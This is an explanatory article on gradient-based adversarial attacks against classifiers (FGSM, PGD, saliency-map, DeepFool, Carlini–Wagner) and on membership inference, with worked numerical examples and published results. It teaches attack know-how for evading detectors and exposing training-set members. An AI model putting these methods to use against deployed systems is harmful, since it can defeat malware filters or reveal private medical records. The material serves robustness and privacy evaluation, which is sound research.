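# Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks and Membership Inference: How They Work and How to Judge the Results

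## Two tests of a trained model: altered inputs and training-set membership

A machine-learning model is a computer program containing numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Researchers use two standard tests to see how well a trained model withstands an opponent. The first concerns the reliability of the model's outputs. The tester deliberately makes a small change to an input so that the model gives a wrong answer or an answer of the tester's choosing. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and using one against a model in service is called evasion. The second test, membership inference, concerns the privacy of the people whose data went into the model. The tester takes a record, such as one patient's file, and tries to work out from access to the model whether that record was in the training data.

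### The loss and its two gradients

Most of the early research concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural-network classifier takes the input as a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

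The loss measures how badly the output fits the right answer. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the first of those three classes is correct and 2.17 if the second is.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give the usual training step, which in simpler notation is

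$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \nabla_w L(w_{\text{old}})$$

where *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss added up over a small batch of training examples, and η for a small constant, the learning rate. The weight gradient, ∇ with the subscript *w*, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Stepping against it brings the loss down.

The loss depends on the input as well as the weights. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute how fast the loss would rise if each pixel's value increased slightly. These rates form the input gradient, and moving the input along it raises the loss. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the first attacks on deep networks as using the training algorithm's gradients to update the input instead of the parameters.

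A made-up classifier with two input features and two classes shows how the weight gradient and the input gradient differ. Its logit is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, and the probability of class A is 1/(1 + *e*^(−logit)). The input (1, 1) has a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73 for A, which is the correct class. The weight gradient is (−0.27, −0.27), so a training step would raise both weights. The input gradient is (−0.54, +0.27), so an attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second. Changing each by 0.4 gives the input (0.6, 1.4), with a logit of −0.2 and a probability of 0.45 for A. The classifier now predicts the wrong class, although its weights are unchanged.

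### What the attacker wants, may change and can see

A claim that a model resisted an attack means little unless the tester states what the attacker was allowed to know and do. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an attacker by their goal, knowledge of the system and ability to change the data.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular class, which is harder. With handwritten digits, for example, only one of the nine wrong classes counts as success. The 2015 paper by Papernot and colleagues also lists a weaker goal, lowering the model's confidence, and another in which the attacker starts with no real input and builds a pattern of noise that the model assigns to a chosen class.

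The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Testers usually write it as ε and measure it with a norm, which turns a list of changes into a single number. The L0 norm counts the features that changed, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. In the example above, the change was (−0.4, +0.4), so its L0 norm is 2, its L2 norm is about 0.57, and its L-infinity norm is 0.4.

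The choice of norm needs a reason. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their choice of L-infinity on the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond differently when every pixel changes by less than that. L-infinity expresses this condition directly. Yet on MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits, they used a budget ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They justified this by noting that the pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Readers therefore need to know the norm, the dataset and the pixel scale to interpret a value of ε.

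For malware, L0 can make more sense, since changing a few features of a file is easier than slightly changing all of them. The 2015 attack by Papernot and colleagues changed only a few pixels in each MNIST image. It reached the chosen class 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. That is a small change by L0, but any one of those pixels may change a great deal.

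There are also two ways to pose the search. Biggio and colleagues fixed the budget and looked for the input that the classifier would get wrong with the most confidence. An input that only just crosses the boundary, they argued, is easy to stop by shifting the decision threshold a little. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed the outcome and minimised the change:

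$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here *r* is the perturbation, *l* is the class the attacker wants, and the last condition keeps each of the *m* pixels in its legal range. The first kind of search yields an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the goal) or a robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly) at a stated budget. The second yields an average distance, so readers cannot compare the two kinds of result directly.

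Attacks also differ in the access they require. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients. Black-box access only allows submitting inputs and reading outputs, which may include scores such as probabilities or just the predicted label. Real cases fall in between. For example, an attacker may lack the weights but have data like the training data, and use it to train a stand-in model. Older papers use the terms loosely. *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) counted an attack as white-box if the attacker had some information about the model or its original training data, even without the weights.

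### Membership as a game with a coin

Membership inference is defined as a game, a device from cryptography. In the version of Carlini and colleagues, a challenger draws a training set from a data distribution and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the attacker a member, which is a record from the training set, or a non-member, which is a fresh record from the same distribution. The attacker may query the model and draw more data from the distribution, and must then say whether the record is a member.

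An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022), a survey of such games, counts any advantage over that baseline as leakage of membership information. This measure depends on members and non-members coming from the same distribution. If members were all photographs from one year and non-members all from the next, an attacker could win by reading the dates, and the result would not show that the model had leaked anything.

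The game also limits the privacy question to what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about anyone else. If a model reveals that a visible trait goes with a genetic disease, anyone can infer something about every person with the trait, including people whose data the model's makers never had. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) pointed out that no useful model can avoid this, so they considered only the additional information revealed about training records. That information can still do harm. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training set can conclude that he has the disease.

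An attacker gives each record a score that is higher the more likely the record is to be in the training set, and predicts that every record scoring above some threshold is a member. The simplest score is the negative of the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss is some evidence of membership.

### Reading the scores: ten records

The table shows an invented example with five members and five non-members. Each record's score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold just below that row's score, so that the attacker labels that record and every record above it as members.

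| Score | Truth | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | member | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | non-member | 20% | 20% |
| 0.95 | member | 40% | 20% |
| 0.90 | member | 60% | 20% |
| 0.80 | non-member | 60% | 40% |
| 0.70 | member | 80% | 40% |
| 0.65 | non-member | 80% | 60% |
| 0.60 | member | 100% | 60% |
| 0.50 | non-member | 100% | 80% |
| 0.30 | non-member | 100% | 100% |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. With the threshold just below 0.90, the attacker labels three of the five members and one of the five non-members as members. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under that curve is the AUC. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above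 a randomly chosen non-member. The member has the higher score in 18 of the table's 25 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for pure guessing.

If the top two records swap scores, so that the non-member has 0.99 and the member 0.97, the AUC falls only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.68. But the attacker can no longer identify any members without a false positive, whereas before the swap they could identify one.

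Carlini and colleagues use this kind of difference to argue against average measures. They compare two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is useless. Their real example was an image classifier with 25,000 training pictures, which they attacked with the simple loss score. The attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. It was good at recognising non-members but could not confidently identify any member.

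They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many non-members. With only five, the smallest rate above zero is 20%, and measuring a rate of 0.1% takes at least a thousand.

### Where the tests came from

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces them to attacks on linear spam filters, beginning in 2004. By 2013 many researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better. That year, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov proposed a detector for malicious PDF files and tested it against evasion. Both then worked with Biggio and colleagues on a gradient attack, which they later used to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. According to *Wild Patterns*, a system's survival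 of an attack that wasn't designed for it is not useful evidence that it would survive a stronger one.

In their PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with keyword counts as the features. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, and the budget limited how many. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files. Neural networks looked much safer, but only because their output was so flat over large regions that the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, the attack became much more effective against the networks.

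Szegedy and colleagues coined "adversarial example" in December 2013 and showed that the problem also affects deep image networks. They altered pictures so slightly that the change was hard to see, and a well-known image network labelled them all as ostriches. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a network still classified 51% of digits correctly when noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The adversarial digits also fooled other models, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. Success on a model other than the one the attacker worked with is called transfer.

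A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, although many people had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε*mn*. With ε at 0.01 and *m* at 0.1, a hundred inputs move the output by 0.1 and a hundred thousand move it by 100, even though no single input has changed noticeably.

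Membership inference came from medical statistics, where researchers had studied "tracing" attacks that detect one person's data in a published summary. Shokri and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in 2016, with an attack that learns from models the attacker trains. On retail purchase data, its median accuracy was 94% against models trained by Google's commercial service and 74% against models trained by Amazon's. On hospital records it exceeded 70%. Carlini and colleagues later objected to average measures like these, which do not show how many customers or patients an attacker could confidently identify as training-set members.

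### Why the same people study both

Nicolas Papernot has worked on both problems since his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University, where he did the 2015 work on digits. He and Ian Goodfellow created CleverHans, an open-source library for measuring how vulnerable models are to adversarial examples. He is now an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, according to his research group's website, cleverhans. He co-directs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and holds a chair at the French institute Inria for 2025–2027.

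Papernot makes his fullest argument for treating the two together in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), the written version of a keynote talk. He observes that almost all learning algorithms assume that the data a model receives in use will be of the same kind as its training data. His example is an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If it receives the records of someone who is merely nearsighted, it must still choose one of the three. An attacker will deliberately look for such inputs, or will query the model to recover sensitive data. Papernot adapts Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it: "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable."

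Both tests require evidence about the worst case, because an attacker picks the worst case and test accuracy is only an average. The two weaknesses seem to have rather different causes, so fixing one gives no assurance about the other. Shokri and colleagues found that overfitting, where a model does better on its training records than on new ones, is a common reason for membership leaks, though not the only one. Adversarial examples do not seem to need overfitting, since those of Szegedy and colleagues also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data.

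Papernot thinks that privacy research is ahead in one respect, because it has a precise definition of success. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a training algorithm outputs. In the form he gives, for any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs, a training algorithm *M* must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]$$

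Here ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the perturbation budget written with the same letter. At ε = 0.1, including a given record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. This bound holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever attack they use, including attacks not yet invented.

Evasion has no counterpart to this. Papernot complains that the field defines attackers by limits on the norm of a perturbation, which he says make sense only for images. He leaves open whether a better definition should refer to the training data, the algorithm or both. The 2013 work on PDFs, however, did base its limit on the application, by counting the keywords an attacker could add without breaking the file.

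## Computing an adversarial input from the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can compute the input gradient exactly, and must then use it to find a small change to the input that alters the model's answer. Published methods differ mainly in which norm of that change they keep small and how much computation they require. Most of these differences are visible in a classifier small enough to work through by hand.

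This example uses a logistic classifier like the earlier two-feature one, but with four features, each between 0 and 1. Its logit is *z* = *w*·*x* + *b*, with weights *w* = (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5) and *b* = 0. The input *x* = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) has true class 1. The logit is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.85, which gives class 1 a probability *p* of about 0.70. An attack has to bring the logit below zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is −(1 − *p*)*w*, or roughly (−0.30, +0.60, −0.15, −0.45).

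### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here *y* is the true class, and the sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1. An L-infinity budget lets each feature change by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker gains nothing by changing any feature by less than ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the class they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

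In the example the signs are (−1, +1, −1, −1). Moving a feature by ε in the direction of its sign lowers the logit by ε times the size of its weight. The four sizes add up to 5, so the logit falls by 5ε. A budget of 0.17 reaches the boundary. A budget of 0.2 gives the input (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), with a logit of −0.15 and a *p* of about 0.46, so the classifier gets it wrong. No other change within that budget would lower the logit further, because the logit is a linear function of the input. In a deep network the gradient describes how the logit changes only near the input, so one step may miss adversarial examples that exist.

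FGSM requires one gradient computation per input, about as much computation as processing one example in training. Goodfellow and colleagues first tried it on a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, a deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The method suits quick checks and large batches, but its failure on a model is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

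### Many steps inside the budget

The usual improvement is to take several smaller steps of size α, computing a new gradient each time and clipping every feature back to within ε of its original value. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, credit this basic iterative method to Alexey Kurakin and colleagues. In the four-feature example, four steps of 0.05 take the logit from 0.85 to 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 and −0.15. The single step of 0.2 also reached −0.15, because the signs of the gradient never change in this example. Extra steps help only when the model is nonlinear, since the signs can then change between steps.

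Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_B\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

*B* is the set of inputs the budget allows, and the projection Π moves any point that has left *B* to the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity this is the clipping just described. For L2 the attacker shrinks the whole change to length ε, and usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

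Mądry and colleagues also started each run at a random point inside the budget and repeated the attack from other random points. The attack succeeds on an image if any run succeeds. To test whether the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points inside the budget, but their losses were very similar, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

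Their results on MNIST show how additional computation strengthens the attack. The table gives the accuracy of one network, which they had trained on attacked digits to make it more resistant, with ε at 0.3.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
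| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The error rate under attack rises from 4.4% to 10.7% without any change to the network, so a tester who stopped at FGSM would have found fewer than half of the errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, their hardened network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 56.1% under FGSM and to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The attack budget was 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

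Restarts help more on MNIST than one would expect from the similar final losses. Twenty restarts of 40 steps each found errors on another 2.8% of the images. For an image close to the boundary, a small difference in loss determines whether a run succeeds, and the attack needs only one of the twenty runs to succeed.

Momentum is another refinement, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). The attacker keeps a running total *g* of past gradients and steps along its sign:

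$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, makes *g* accumulate directions and prevents a single very large gradient from dominating it. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 0.3 on the first step and −0.1 on the second. The plain method would reverse that pixel's direction on the second step. With μ at 1, the total is 0.2, so the pixel keeps moving the same way.

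Momentum is mainly useful to attackers who intend to use the adversarial input on a different model. Plain iterated attacks are stronger than FGSM on the model they start from but tend to transfer less well. Momentum keeps the direction of the steps steadier, which recovers some of the lost transferability. A momentum attack applied to several models at once won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, according to the CleverHans report by Papernot and colleagues. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still attributes the better transfer to the steadier direction.

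### Changing as few features as possible

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2015, changes as few features as it can, whereas FGSM and PGD normally change every feature. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, one for each pair of input feature and output class. Papernot and colleagues illustrated its use with a tiny network that had learned the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is very large there and close to zero over most of the input space, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change in the input will change the output most.

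For a target class *t*, the attacker gives each feature *i* a saliency score:

$$S(x,t)[i]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}<0 \text{ or } \displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*F* with a subscript is the output for that class. A feature scores above zero only if increasing it raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other classes' outputs. The attacker changes the highest-scoring feature by a fixed amount, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the model predicts the target class or the number of changes reaches a limit. In the four-feature example, the second feature is the only one whose increase makes class 0 more likely. Raising it from 0.2 to its maximum of 1 takes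 the logit to −0.75. An attacker who could only lower features would set the fourth to zero and then the first, reaching −0.20 after two changes.

On images of digits, very few single pixels met both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs of pixels. One pixel might raise the target class's output by 5 but raise the other classes' by 0.1, while another lowers the target's by 0.5 and the others' by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target's output by 4.5 and lower the others' by 5.9. They also took derivatives of the last layer before the softmax, because the softmax made the derivatives extreme.

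The 97% success rate came from 270,000 attacks that turned pixels fully on and changed at most 14.5% of the image. In a smaller trial of attacks that turned pixels off, 64.7% succeeded. People could see the changes but were usually not misled by them. Among 349 online participants, those shown digits with less than 14.29% of the pixels changed named about 90% correctly, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits.

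Scoring pairs takes much more computation as images grow. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated that a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would require 2³⁶ operations per step, and they could not run the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. JSMA suits inputs with few features, or ones where the attacker has reason to limit the number of changes.

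### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

A tester may want to know how far away the nearest misclassified input is, without fixing a budget beforehand. For a linear classifier there is a formula. The shortest L2 route to the boundary runs straight along the weights:

$$r = -\frac{z(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

In the example, the squared length of *w* is 7.5, so the attacker multiplies *w* by −0.85/7.5. The resulting change is (−0.113, +0.227, −0.057, −0.170), with an L2 length of about 0.31. FGSM reaches the boundary by changing every feature by 0.17. Its change has a greater L2 length, 0.34, but the largest change to any single feature is smaller, 0.17 instead of 0.227.

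*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the formula to deep networks. At each step, the attacker treats the network as linear around the current input. For every other class, they estimate the distance to its boundary by dividing the gap between that class's output and the current class's by the length of the difference between the two outputs' gradients. They move the input to the nearest estimated boundary and repeat until the predicted class changes. They then lengthen the total change by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

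The approximation can introduce error. In the logistic example, if the attacker applies the formula to the probability minus 0.5, which is curved, rather than to the logit, the first step crosses the boundary but has length 0.35 instead of 0.31. The search is also greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. It works only for untargeted attacks.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet, its average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, but it took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.08. This comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for FGSM on all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so images that needed only a small change received a much larger one. A fairer comparison is with the 2013 optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues,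 which also searches for a small L2 change on each image. On one MNIST network, that method's average change was 25% of the image's L2 length and took more than four seconds per image, while DeepFool's was 20% and took 0.11 seconds.

### When the loss goes flat: the Carlini–Wagner attack

The cross-entropy gradient in the four-feature example contains the factor 1 − *p*, which is 0.30. Multiplying all four weights by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, and its boundary is still 0.17 away. But the logit is now 85, and 1 − *p* is about 10⁻³⁷. A program that stores *p* as a 32-bit number rounds it to 1 and computes a gradient of exactly zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, so the model looks robust. Carlini and Wagner found this problem, called saturation, in networks hardened by defensive distillation, whose logits had an average total magnitude of 482, compared with 5.8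 in an ordinary network.

They avoided the problem by working with the logits, *Z*, which do not saturate. Their loss for a target class *t* is the margin by which the strongest other class beats it:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With κ at zero, *f* is positive until the target class ties for the highest score and then stays at zero, so pushing further doesn't reduce the loss. With a larger κ, the attacker aims for a more confident mistake. In the version with weights a hundred times larger, the gradient of this loss is 100*w*, so the attacker can still use it to choose a direction.

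The attacker then looks for the change δ that solves

$$\text{minimise}\;\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

The constant *c* sets the weight of the penalty for failing to fool the model. In the original four-feature example, the best δ is −*cw*/2 until the logit reaches zero, which leaves a logit of 0.85 − 3.75*c*. At *c* = 0.1 the logit is still 0.475 and the attack fails, because a larger change would add more to the distance term than it would remove from the penalty. The attack reaches the boundary at *c* ≈ 0.227, with the same 0.31 change as DeepFool. A binary search between 0 and 1 tries 0.5 and 0.25, which succeed, then 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.219, which fail, then 0.234, which succeeds, and continues towards 0.227. In a deep network, too large a *c* makes the penalty outweigh the distance term, so the search moves quickly towards the target class without keeping the change small.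 The attacker therefore wants the smallest *c* that works.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner replaced each pixel with ½(tanh(*u*) + 1), which is always in that range, and searched over *u*. Any optimiser can then run without clipping. This includes Adam, which adapts its step size and stores a history of past gradients that clipping would disturb.

They tested seven losses with three ways of enforcing the range, on 1,000 MNIST images. With random target classes and the tanh substitution, the margin loss always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with an average change of 4.35. Three losses built from the softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. The average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A *c* large enough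 to move the search away from the original image was therefore about a million times too large near the adversarial example. The tanh substitution mattered much less than the choice of loss, since the margin loss with simple projection gave a slightly smaller average change of 3.41.

For the easiest target class, the finished attack produced L2 changes of 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. The attack also has versions for the L0 and L-infinity norms. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least to the result, and repeats until the attack fails. In the four-feature example, it freezes the third, first and fourth features in turn and ends by raising the second from 0.2 to 0.625. The L-infinity norm penalises only the largest change, so ordinary descent swings back and forth between two features.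 To prevent this, the L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as never worse than earlier ones, but one of their results contradicts this. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the iterated sign method found adversarial inputs with an average L-infinity change of 0.0078, smaller than the 0.0092 from their attack. Their attack did much better on hard targets. When the target was the least likely class on ImageNet, the iterated method succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 0.03, while their attack succeeded every time with an average change of 0.01.

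Carlini and Wagner estimated that their attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L-infinity methods. In their comparison of losses, they ran 10,000 optimiser steps for each of 20 values of *c*, or 200,000 steps per image, though 1,000 steps usually came close to the final result. The attack suits careful measurement of the smallest adversarial L2 change on a few hundred or a thousand inputs.

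### Choosing the method and its settings

The table compares the results for the four-feature input. The saliency-map attack goes well past the boundary and the others only reach it.

| Method | Change to the features | Features changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD | (−0.17, +0.17, −0.17, −0.17) | 4 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner L2 | (−0.11, +0.23, −0.06, −0.17) | 4 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
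| Saliency map | (0, +0.80, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | (0, +0.43, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The choice of attack should therefore depend on the norm in the claim being tested. PGD is the natural choice for a claim about accuracy within an L-infinity budget. Under an attack that minimises L2, the example would appear safe at a budget of 0.2, because the perturbation that attack finds needs a budget of 0.23.

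The attacker must next choose a loss. Cross-entropy works well when the model is not too confident. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their CIFAR-10 network and got 45.8% accuracy with cross-entropy in 20 steps and 46.8% with the Carlini–Wagner loss in 30. On a saturated model, the choice of loss can determine whether the attack succeeds completely or fails completely. A tester can check for saturation by counting how many inputs have a gradient of exactly zero. With little extra effort, the tester can also run both losses and count an input as broken if either succeeds.

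Step size and the number of steps need to be set together, because a random start can put a feature at one edge of its range when the best value is at the other, 2ε away. Suppose the example attack starts at (0.7, 0.1, 0.45, 0.1), which is inside a budget of 0.2, and takes steps of 0.05. Four steps were enough from the original input, but from this start they leave the logit at 0.175 and the attack fails. It needs six. In general, the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. The main MNIST attack by Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε at 0.3, a total of 0.4 when 2ε is 0.6, which may be part of why 100 steps did better. If the steps are very large, the search jumps between the edges of the budget and doesn't converge.

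No formula gives the right number of steps or restarts. In practice, an evaluator can keep increasing both until robust accuracy stops falling. The MNIST figures were still falling at 2,000 gradient computations per image, so 89.3% is best read as an upper limit on that network's robust accuracy.

### Why such small changes are enough

A change of 0.17 per feature is fairly large on a scale from 0 to 1, but the change needed shrinks as features are added. For a linear classifier, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary is the size of the logit divided by the L1 norm of the weights, here 0.85/5. The L1 norm grows in proportion to the number of features, while the logit grows more slowly if positive and negative contributions partly cancel. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a small logit relative to the weights as the condition for small adversarial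 changes.

If weights have random signs, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the logit grows only with the square root of the number of features. For weights and inputs of the same typical size as in the example, the required budget would be about 0.012 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. With the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph, it would be about 0.0009, which is less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image. This argument depends on the cancellation. If the input repeated the same four features 196 times, the logit would grow as fast as the norm and the budget would stay at 0.17.

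Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks, reasoning that designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. When they varied ε along the FGSM direction for a digit, the network's logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers covered long, continuous ranges of ε instead of isolated pockets. They also found that when a deep network and a shallow linear one both misclassified the same adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 images. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted".

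The linear explanation is most accurate close to the input. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image, and the match with that gradient got worse as the perturbation budget grew. The explanation also takes the weights as given, so it does not show why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an answer to that. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With the two classes written as *y* = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the class on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

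$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Training for accuracy rewards both kinds equally.

Two made-up features show how this leads to weights that an attacker can exploit. The first averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Both separate the classes equally well. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the best classifier weights each in proportion to its mean divided by its variance, which is 3.3 for the first and 50 for the second. In the class with positive means, each feature then adds 1 to the score on average. Lowering both features by 0.04 reduces the first's contribution only to 0.87 but takes the second's to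 −1. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two normally distributed classes, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and those in the attacker's norm.

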